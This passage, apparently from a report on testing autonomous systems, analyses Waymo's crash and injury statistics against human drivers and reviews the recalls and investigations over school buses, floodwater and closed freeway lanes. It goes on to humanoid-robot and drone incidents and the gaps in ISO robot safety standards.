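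Every front-to-rear crash has one vehicle that hits and one that gets hit, so human drivers would be hit from behind in about half of their 169 expected crashes, or 85. If Jang's ratio applies to Waymo's 88 crashes, someone hit the robotaxi from behind in about 78 of them. By this rough calculation, nearly all of the 48% reduction would come from Waymo's cars rarely running into the vehicle ahead, and other drivers would run into them almost as often as they run into anyone else. Teoh and colleagues found a larger improvement, with other vehicles hitting Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, but they had only 13 such crashes and couldn't rule out no improvement.

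Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Waymo wrote these accounts too, but a car waiting at a red light could probably have done little to avoid being hit.

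When Waymo's cars seemed to make mistakes, they had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot. It then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car off. Staying still after a collision is usually the right response, but here it prolonged the harm.

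The comparison leaves out some harm from badly placed stops. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in a traffic lane where there was no shoulder. Just over two minutes later, a driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

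Waymo's comparison excludes this crash because it happened on a freeway and involved no contact with the Waymo. The contact rule is fair in one sense, since police records don't count untouched vehicles for human drivers either. But a car that stops whenever it can't continue may cause more of these crashes than a person would, and the comparison can't show whether it does. The omission is probably small so far, since the Waymo was untouched in only two of the 78 crashes.

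Excluding freeways leaves a larger gap, because they accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a collision, such as when robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses.

Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because some robotaxis are empty, which leaves fewer people to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos had nobody inside. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. The figure was 44% for occupied driverless cars, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. But they can't explain most of Waymo's overall record. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with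 an airbag deployment, the same reduction as for injuries.

Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software, so a dangerous release might not show in an average built up over years. The fleet has grown quickly, yet its reduction in injury crashes has stayed at 82%. Waymo reported that figure over 170 million miles in March 2026, over 220 million in June 2026, and later over 271.3 million. The roughly 100 million miles driven in the first half of 2026 must therefore have been about as safe, relative to human drivers, as the miles before them. This rules out a large and lasting deterioration, though a bad release that ran for a week could still go unnoticed.

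### Deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, there would be about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven.

At least two people died in crashes involving driverless Waymos during those miles. In January 2025, according to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability, a Tesla going about 95 miles an hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo at a red light. One person died. In September 2025, as Understanding AI reports, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park. The collision threw the rider into the path of another car. A third person died after the period Waymo's figures cover. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him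 to hit Waymo* (2026) describes an August crash in Dallas in which a car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane.

None of these accounts suggests that the Waymo started the crash. But the human figure includes drivers who were not to blame, so a fair comparison has to count all the deaths. Waymos were involved in two fatal crashes where human drivers would have been involved in six. That is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a fatal crash rate anywhere from 96% lower than that of human drivers to about 20% higher. There may also have been deaths that these reports don't cover.

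Waymo has tried to fill the gap by simulating fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The low serious-injury rate makes these results plausible, but the simulations covered crashes that people caused, so they can't show whether the software would cause fatal crashes of its own.

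### Companies that publish no mileage

All these rates are for Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. US companies must report their crashes to the federal government, but no national rule requires them to report their mileage. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company.

Teoh and colleagues counted 38 police-reportable crashes of Cruise's driverless cars in 2023, compared with 16 for Waymo. To match Waymo's rate that year, Cruise would have had to drive about 22 million miles before it stopped driverless operations in October. The researchers had no mileage data for Cruise, so they could not check whether it came close.

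Tesla discloses even less. According to Understanding AI, Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, but it redacted almost everything important from its reports, including the descriptions of what happened. Its robotaxi service was also much smaller than Waymo's, so a few months without a reported injury are little evidence of its safety.

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that its cars had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. That mileage would be enough for a useful estimate of its injury rate, but the Chinese government does not release crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors also remove people's posts about crashes.

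Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, so that companies that don't publish their mileage could be included. Suppose 20% of human drivers' crashes involve one vehicle turning across another's path, but only 8% of robotaxis' crashes do. That difference is informative even if we don't know how far the robotaxis have driven. But it can't show whether robotaxis are safer, because a company with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

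Jang used a language model to classify the federal reports and compared 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which a vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share involving only one vehicle was also much smaller, at between 19% and 56% of the human share, depending on which crashes Jang counted as serious enough to compare. The single-vehicle result is more reliable because the language model tended to put too many crashes in that category, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

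Waymo accounts for 79% of the 576 crashes, so the industry results largely reflect Waymo's cars. The other companies' cars also rarely ran into the vehicle ahead, but that estimate is very uncertain. The companies' wording also affected the language model's output. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified this in only 7. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the contact records.

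Earlier work suggests that robotaxis may do worse than human drivers in some conditions. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, found that automated vehicles had fewer accidents than human drivers in most matched conditions, but about five times the odds of an accident at dawn or dusk and twice the odds when turning. Their data included cars with driver-assistance systems, which still rely on a human driver, so the findings may not apply to robotaxis. Jang's turning result, which seems to point the other way, concerns one kind of turn and the mix of crashes rather than the risk of having one.

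Better records would make it easier to resolve such differences. Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their mileage every month, by location and by whether a person was supervising the car. They also want one clearly marked final report for each crash, because reading every account by hand, as they did, will not be practical as fleets grow.

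## What investigations of robotaxi failures found

Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses, entered closed freeway lanes and driven into floodwater. Two US agencies have investigated events like these. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can demand information and recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes and makes recommendations, which companies don't have to follow.

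Most of the published detail comes from recall reports, which Waymo writes and NHTSA posts on its website. The agencies have not finished their own investigations, so the causes given here are largely the company's account. Waymo owns every car, and it carries out a recall by changing the software, the maps or the conditions in which the cars may drive, without taking them to a garage.

### A software update and stopped school buses

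An American school bus has flashing red lights and a folding stop sign, called a stop arm, on its side. Drivers have to stop while children get on or off, and on an undivided road, oncoming drivers usually have to stop too.

Waymo's software had a feature meant to keep its cars from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 the company released software that used a new method to predict what other road users would do, and by mid-September it was in wide use. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions triggered the older feature at the wrong moment. A car would stop or slow down for a school bus, calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the bus was still signalling.

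The first event that Waymo traced to this behaviour happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Waymo found it through its own field monitoring. On the same date in Atlanta, a Waymo left a side street beside a stopped bus, halted, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing close to students getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October, which it explained in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The two accounts may describe the same event, though they differ on whether the car stopped.

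Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault.

Austin's school district had meanwhile documented 19 violations. In one of them, according to The Robot Report, a car passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* to ask whether it planned a recall. On 2 December, Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

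Waymo evidently assumed that improving how its cars predicted traffic would not change how they behaved around school buses. Each function made sense on its own, as with the vehicle whose mapping software removed pedestrians from the images that its obstacle avoidance needed.

A track test could probably have exposed the fault. A stopped bus with flashing lights is an obvious scenario to test, and there is little doubt about what the law requires. But a car might have passed a test with one standard layout, because its response depended on what the software predicted the bus and other vehicles would do. Waymo hasn't said publicly why its pre-release checks missed the problem.

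Ordinary test driving was much less likely to reveal the fault than a staged bus stop. NHTSA estimated that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week that autumn, so they covered roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November, or 1.5 million for each citation. At that rate, testers who drove 400,000 miles at random would have had about a one in four chance of an event that led to a citation. Staging a bus stop takes minutes, but someone has to think of repeating it after a change to the prediction software.

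Waymo's account of the cause is plausible but may be incomplete. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations from May 2025 to January 2026, a period that begins three months before the August release. Any violations before the release would need another explanation.

Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the behaviour was new, Waymo's earlier miles had not predicted it. The cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release.

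### The remote agent's answer

On the morning of 12 January 2026, two months after the fix, a bus stopped in the right-hand lane of an undivided road in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence that followed, as a preliminary account:

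1. Three other vehicles passed the bus, travelling in the same direction as the bus.
2. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise the cars from elsewhere without steering them: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A fourth vehicle passed the bus, in the lane next to the Waymo.
4. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo drove on past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.
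6. A vehicle that had been behind the Waymo passed the bus too.

The car acted correctly until it asked for help and a remote agent wrongly reported that there were no signals to obey. The November fix changed how the software weighed blocking a vehicle against staying stopped for a bus, so it could not prevent the agent's error.

Waymo's system assumed that a remote person would correct the software's uncertainty, and here that assumption failed. NTSB has not said why the agent answered "No", and the kind of test that could have caught the problem depends on the reason. If the picture was unclear, a test of the video link might have shown it. If the agent was hurried or misread the question, Waymo would have had to test its staff, for example by mixing recorded bus stops into an ordinary shift and counting the wrong answers. The car would have passed a track test on its own, because it stopped.

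Five other vehicles broke the same rule within moments, but this one stop can't show whether Waymos break it more often than other vehicles do. NTSB examined the stop because a Waymo had passed the bus, and at many other stops that morning every driver may have waited. The last of the five may also have passed the bus because the Waymo did.

### Whether the fix worked

By 23 January 2026, when the NTSB opened its investigation, the Austin district's count of violations had risen from 19 to 23. Cameras on the buses had recorded them, and a district spokesperson told Education Week that the violations had continued after the recall.

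On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Such a query can lead to a new or wider recall. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA kept the totals confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the filing. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

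Both statements could be true. The faulty software was in general use for about nine weeks, while the year after the fix had roughly four times as many school weeks. If NHTSA's count runs to the autumn of 2026, most of the incidents would fall after the fix even if it had cut weekly incidents by 70%, and Waymo's fleet was also growing. The fix didn't end the problem, but it may still have reduced it.

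The later incidents may also have different causes, which NHTSA wants to establish. At least one, the January case, involved a wrong answer from a person. Waymo's fix had passed the company's own validation before release. That validation could have been sound for the fault the engineers had found but missed other faults that could lead a car to pass a bus.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do it before deciding on the December recall. According to Koopman, Waymo has said that its cars did better than people even before the fix, but Koopman's own rough calculation suggests they are perhaps ten times worse. Settling the dispute requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met, because twenty violations in 2,000 encounters would be alarming, while twenty in 200,000 might be better than the local drivers' record. NHTSA asked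 Waymo for this number, for every car, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

Koopman also argues that a person who broke this rule dozens of times would probably lose their licence. This is a fair point about consequences, because the whole fleet runs on the same software and states have no points system for software. But it is too harsh as a comparison of skill. Waymo's software drives two million miles a week, about as far as 8,000 typical American drivers, and 8,000 people would also commit some school-bus violations in a year.

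### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but kept going. The flood swept the car away, according to The Washington Times (2026). Nobody was hurt.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes a defect that may cause a car on a faster road to slow down but not stop when it detects a possibly impassable flooded lane. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with two generations of Waymo's system, including software dating back to March 2022. The fault therefore didn't come from a recent update, and it could have been present for four years without appearing until a car encountered a flood on a faster road.

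The sensors worked in this case, but the cars responded wrongly. Waymo hasn't explained why the cars treated faster roads differently. One possible reason is that a car that stops there may be hit from behind. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise for a puddle, but it doesn't help when the water is deep enough to float the car.

Developers could have anticipated this failure without a real flood, since every driver knows that roads flood. A test track with a shallow basin, or a simulator that reported "possible deep water ahead", would have shown that the car didn't stop. Setting the threshold for stopping is harder. A car that stopped for every large puddle would block traffic each time it rained, so testers would need to try many depths, speeds and road types to find out when the software stops the car. People misjudge floodwater too. They drive into it every year, often because they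 can't tell how deep it is, and some of them drown. A Waymo that had already classed the water as possibly impassable had a better warning than many of those drivers get.

### Closed freeway lanes

A week and a half before the flood, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding some other freeway hazard. The second possibility would resemble the school-bus fault, in which a rule for avoiding one problem also overrode a more important rule.

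These 13 entries happened on only three days. Cars with the same software are likely to misread the same closure, so three is a better starting point than 13 for estimating how often the software fails at closures.

Waymo's June update made its cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority over other hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote staff more scope to help. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

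The failures recurred in the autumn, when Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes two cases that particularly concerned California's Department of Motor Vehicles. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on another freeway, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. The department barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then withdrew its freeway service in every city. A second recall, of 4,488 vehicles, followed.

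Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and attributes the incidents to unusual circumstances. Most freeway trips don't pass through roadworks, but roadworks are a familiar part of driving, and anyone with a track and some cones can stage them. Paoletto (2026) notes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo's procedure for expanding to new places includes closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads.

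A test track can't easily reproduce the variety of real roadworks. Crews set out cones around whatever they are repairing, leave gaps for their own lorries and move things during the night. The June fix may have worked for layouts like those in Phoenix and the Bay Area and failed on others, as the theory of the heavy tail would predict. Or it may have been a poor fix for a single fault. Waymo's published explanations are too brief to show which is true, but more testing of the same kind would help much more if the fix was poor.

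Some human drivers also follow the wrong line of cones into a closed lane. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published a comparison of how often robotaxis and human drivers do this, and Waymo's crash figures leave out freeways.

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over how its cars behave at junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, something then briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed. The software apparently dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer. A human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there. Testers could reproduce this by driving a van between the car and someone in uniform, but they would first have to anticipate that something might block the car's view. Waymo finished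 updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

### Why Waymo first limited where the cars drive

For the flood and the freeway closures, Waymo's first step was to narrow the operational design domain. The dates show why this is attractive:

| Failure | First known event | Limits on driving | Software fix complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 22 September 2025 | None known | 17 November 2025 |
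| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | After 20 April, and again from 19 May | 29 June 2026 |
| Floodwater on faster roads | 20 April 2026 | The same day | Still in development in May 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | From 11 November | Still in development in late November |

A software fix requires engineers to find the cause, write a change and check that it doesn't break something else. The August release shows what can happen when that check fails. Restricting when and where the cars drive works even if nobody yet understands the fault. After the flood, Waymo tightened its weather rules and changed its maps to keep the cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. In its recall letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA lists these measures as interim and asks for a description of the final remedy.

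Such limits depend on someone recognising the danger in advance. A ban on freeways is easy to enforce, but a ban on roads that might flood relies on forecasts and records of where water collects, so it would not cover a burst water main on a dry day. Limits also reduce the company's business and deprive passengers of a useful service, which gives Waymo a reason to lift them as soon as a fix looks ready. Waymo lifted the freeway limits in June, and by October its cars were entering closed lanes again.

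School buses would have suited this approach fairly well, because they run at predictable hours. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students travelled to and from school. Waymo refused, according to Koopman, who suggests that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars or routed them around the buses' known positions.

A fleet that handles a few rare situations worse than people do may still be worth running if it prevents many deaths overall, as a reader of Koopman's article suggested. But in Austin, Waymo could have paused service for a few hours on school days and kept most of the benefit. Some passengers would then have travelled with human drivers, who have more injury crashes. Nobody has published an estimate of how many more injuries this would have caused, so it is hard to say whether Waymo's refusal to pause was reasonable. The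 case for a pause was strongest in the weeks before 17 November, when Waymo knew about the fault and many cars were still running the old software.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Unlike the cases above, this one involved an injury, but it is also the case where it is least clear that the car did anything wrong.

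The empty car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned into a side street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one on the side away from the Waymo, walked to its front and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but struck her near its front right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives these preliminary facts, based on video from the car and a school camera.

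Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day and described the injuries as minor. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas NTSB's later account describes a queue. After the collision, a Waymo remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

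It is unclear how far away the car was when the girl came into view. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 7.5 metres to stop from 17 mph. With the same braking, a person who takes a second and a half to react needs about 15 metres from that speed, and about 25 metres from the street's 25 mph limit. If she appeared 10 metres ahead, the software should have been able to stop in time, but an ordinary driver would probably have hit her. If she appeared 4 metres ahead, neither could have stopped in time, and the only way to avoid her would have been to drive more slowly beforehand.

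NHTSA is therefore investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious, given the time of day, the school and the children nearby, and whether it kept to the speed limits. The crash happened about 12 metres beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. A car needs only about a metre more to stop from 17 mph than from 15 mph, but if this car was already doing 17 mph inside the zone, it was breaking the limit.

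No investigation has established that an assumption failed in this case. A child stepping out between stopped cars outside a school is one of the most predictable dangers in driving, and it's a standard scene for track tests with a dummy. Such a test would show how soon the car detects the child and how hard it brakes, but not what speed is acceptable beside a line of cars at drop-off time. To always be able to stop short of anyone who might step out, a car would have to pass the line at little more than walking pace. Some careful parents drive that slowly outside a school, but many other people don't.

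The danger was foreseen, whatever the investigators find. If the car reacted quickly and was going at a sensible speed, a good driver could also have had this crash. If it didn't take the school into account, the fault would lie in the requirements, as with the missing rule about hidden areas in the parked-car example.

### Failures that nobody reports

How each case came to light affects how much readers can conclude from the cases as a group. A crash report from Waymo prompted NHTSA's investigation in Santa Monica. The school-bus investigation began with a media report, since illegally passing a bus without hitting anyone doesn't produce a crash report. Without the footage from Atlanta, NHTSA might have taken much longer to learn of the violation.

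Austin is prominent in the school-bus case largely because its buses carry cameras. In Atlanta, as Koopman notes, the reports depended on someone seeing the car. A city without cameras or attentive bystanders could have had just as many violations and reported none, so the two cities' counts are weak evidence of where the cars behaved worse. NHTSA had one incident on file when it opened its investigation, but it considered earlier ones very likely because the fleet had driven so far.

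Waymo found the event of 22 September through its own monitoring, without a complaint or a citation. It can search its recordings for similar events once it knows what to look for, but outsiders can't check how much these searches miss. They also can't tell whether a company that publishes fewer failures has cars that drive better or looks for failures less carefully. NHTSA tried to address this in its information request by asking how Waymo first learned of each incident.

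A controlled test could have found nearly all of these faults, but that is easier to see in hindsight. Before April 2026, a tester would have had to choose a flooded 40 mph road from thousands of possible scenes, and would have had equally good reasons to choose fog or a fallen tree. The faults that testers found and removed before release don't appear in any investigation, so these cases can't show what share of dangerous behaviour the tests caught.

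## What incidents with robots and drones show about testing sector by sector

American robotaxi companies must report their crashes to the federal government. Operators of robots on pavements, in restaurants and at public shows mostly have no such duty, so outsiders tend to learn of an accident because someone filmed it. A video can show how a person got hurt, but it can't be used to calculate an injury rate, because nobody has counted the hours these machines spend among people.

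### A kick at an amusement park

In June 2026, news outlets reported that a G1 humanoid robot, made by the Chinese company Unitree, had kicked a kindergarten-age boy during a martial arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang, north-west China. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that the boy leaned in close and the robot's foot hit his abdomen during a spinning kick. He doubled over in pain but was not seriously hurt. According to *Robot Kicks Small Child In Stomach During Event* (Zwiezen, 2026), his mother complained that staff were "slow to react".

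Accounts differ on who controlled the robot. Lim describes a type of show in which operators program the moves beforehand. The boy's parents said staff were operating the robot, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026). According to the subheading of Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026), engineers said the robot worked "as intended", but the article names no engineers and gives no evidence for this.

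On either account, the kick came from a move that a person had chosen, and the robot carried it out without responding to a child within reach. This makes the robot a marginal case of an autonomous system. The hazard was also easy to foresee, and a tester could have exposed it by standing a dummy next to the robot.

The published figures are a poor guide to how hard the kick was. Lim compares its force, about 100 newtons, to a 10-kilogram object, but that is the object's weight at rest. Prada cites a weight of about 70 pounds (32 kilograms) and a joint torque of over 100 newton metres, which measures how strongly a joint can turn. The force of a blow depends on the speed of the foot, the mass behind it and how quickly it stops. If 2 kilograms of foot and leg moving at 5 metres a second stop within 20 milliseconds, the average force is 500 newtons.

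An emergency stop would probably not have helped, because a kick lasts about as long as it takes someone to reach for the button. A rope two or three metres from the robot would have kept people out of its reach, as a fence does in a factory.

Lim also reports that a G1 injured a child at a festival in Shanxi province in March when it swung its arm during a dance. In the same month, according to Zwiezen, three employees of a California restaurant had to restrain a robot waiter that wouldn't stop dancing. Both reports are brief, but in each case the robot apparently continued a routine when people nearby needed it to stop.

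### Delivery robots and drones

Delivery robots can cause trouble without hitting anyone at speed. In September 2025, one stopped in front of a man on a mobility scooter on a pavement in West Hollywood, California, and the two collided. Stopping is the usual safe response for a small wheeled robot, but it works less well when the person nearby can't easily step around the robot.

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones flew into the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one shortly after the other. The Federal Aviation Administration and the National Transportation Safety Board opened investigations. Amazon said it had found no fault in the drones and would inspect the area more carefully for moving obstacles such as cranes. This suggests the company's preparations had not accounted for the crane.

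Cranes and children at an amusement park are both ordinary things to encounter. None of these cases shows that a harm was too rare for a test programme to find, but they raise the question of whether any rules required the relevant test.

### What the robot standards cover

Most of the rules come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose committees of manufacturers and safety specialists write standards for particular types of machine.

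| Standard | Machines | Status | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and the cells they work in | New edition published in February 2025 | Workplaces without public access |
| ISO/TS 15066 | Robot arms that work beside people | Issued in 2016; the new ISO 10218 incorporates its requirements | Workplaces |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | 2014 edition; its replacement was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026 | Homes, shops and other non-industrial places |
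| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Committee draft in June 2026 | Workplaces that exclude or restrict the public |

According to ISO (2025), ISO 10218-1 does not cover hazards that arise when "the public, all ages or non-working adults have access", or the hazards of a robot moving around on a mobile platform. Part 2, on complete robot cells, has similar exclusions (ISO, 2025). Taking a certified factory arm to a trade fair therefore removes one of the conditions behind its certificate, even if the arm itself is unchanged.

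ISO 13482 is the closest fit for robots that operate among the public. The draft of its new edition (ISO, 2024) has sections on collisions, falls after a collision, autonomous decisions and whether people notice the robot. But it excludes flying robots, medical devices, toys and anything faster than 20 km/h. It leaves autonomous cargo carriers to a separate electrical standard, IEC 63281-2-2, and sets no requirements for robots in road traffic, so a delivery robot that crosses a street needs rules from another source.

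ISO standards are voluntary, but once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a machine built to it meets the corresponding legal requirements, according to the catalogue entry for the ISO (2024) draft. The draft of ISO 13482 has annexes for both the EU's Machinery Directive and the new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which replaces it on 20 January 2027. If the EU hasn't cited the new edition of the standard by that date, makers can still sell service robots, but they will have to show compliance in another way.

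### How hard a robot may touch someone

A collaborative arm works without a fence, so engineers limit its speed and force to prevent injury in a collision. ISO/TS 15066 gave limits for different parts of the body. In 2025, after nearly eight years of revision, ISO moved these requirements into ISO 10218 (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025).

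Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* that most of the standard's original limits were preliminary and came from unverified data in older literature. They ran an experiment with 112 volunteers to establish better limits for blows and pinching.

Another experiment, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022), used the third quartile as its representative value and found that three quarters of the volunteers had already felt pain at forces below the ISO/TS 15066 limits. They reached the most pain they could bear at forces above the limits, and even then only a few had minor bruises. The limits therefore seem to protect people like these volunteers from injury, but not from pain.

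Nobody could ethically run the same experiment on four-year-olds. A child's chest is smaller and more flexible than an adult's, and a robot arm that brushes a worker's hip may strike a child's face. The limits may still leave enough safety margin for children, but tests on adults can't establish that.

### Why a humanoid can fall when the power goes off

A factory arm is bolted to the floor. When the power goes off, brakes hold its joints, so it stays in place without a computer controlling it.

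Cutting the power to a walking humanoid robot can make it more dangerous to a child beside it. A standing humanoid keeps its weight above its feet by constantly adjusting its joints. When it walks, its weight moves beyond the foot on the ground, and it has to place the other foot in time to catch itself. Without power, its knees can fold and it can fall within about a second. A 32-kilogram robot walking at 1 metre a second has 16 joules of kinetic energy. If its centre of mass drops by half a metre in a fall, it releases about 157 joules, roughly ten times as much.

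Its designers therefore want it to stop while keeping its balance. This takes time, and the robot can't act on a command that arrives mid-step until its foot is down. Ding and colleagues, whose factory cell also used a G1, measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. They cut the robot's communications in four ways, three times each, and in all 12 trials it came to a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. For conventional machines, they cite a Siemens reference design whose power-cutting switches have an estimated 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours.

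The comparison is slightly unfair because engineers calculate the second figure from long experience with standard parts. Balancing software has no such history yet, but certification depends largely on having one.

No existing standard fits these machines well. According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, which ISO published for comment, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not deal with their mobility, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. Novanta, which is taking part in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. The new standard is therefore due around mid-2028.

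ISO 25785-1 would not have applied in Xinjiang even if it had been finished. The draft, as ISO describes it, covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator, so it would have excluded this robot for a second reason if the boy's parents are right. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and likewise found that the adaptation of key standards lags behind the technology.

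China is writing its own rules while it expands the use of these robots. A draft plan from August 2026 calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). A separate government programme aims for regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026 and the capacity to deploy robots on the scale of 10,000 units. Zhou and Zhang (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, that on 2 December the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory standards, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety. A planned standard on ethical design would require a user to confirm any intimate physical contact with the robot. It is less clear how such a rule would protect bystanders, since only the user is asked to confirm.

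### One child, four machines

Suppose a four-year-old, about a metre tall, comes within reach of a machine. Engineers can make each of the four machines below safer, but the tests for these machines assume different things about the child.

| Machine | Main protection | What testers measure | What they presume about the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced arm | Fence and gate switch | Whether opening the gate stops the arm, and how quickly | There are no children in the building |
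| Collaborative arm | Limits on force and pressure | Force on an instrument that stands in for a body part | The child can withstand what an adult can |
| Humanoid behind a light curtain | Distance and a balanced stop | Time between someone breaking the beam and the robot standing still | The child approaches at an adult's walking pace |
| Pavement delivery robot | Low speed, sensors and a soft cover | Estimated injuries to a crash-test dummy | The child does not run into the robot |

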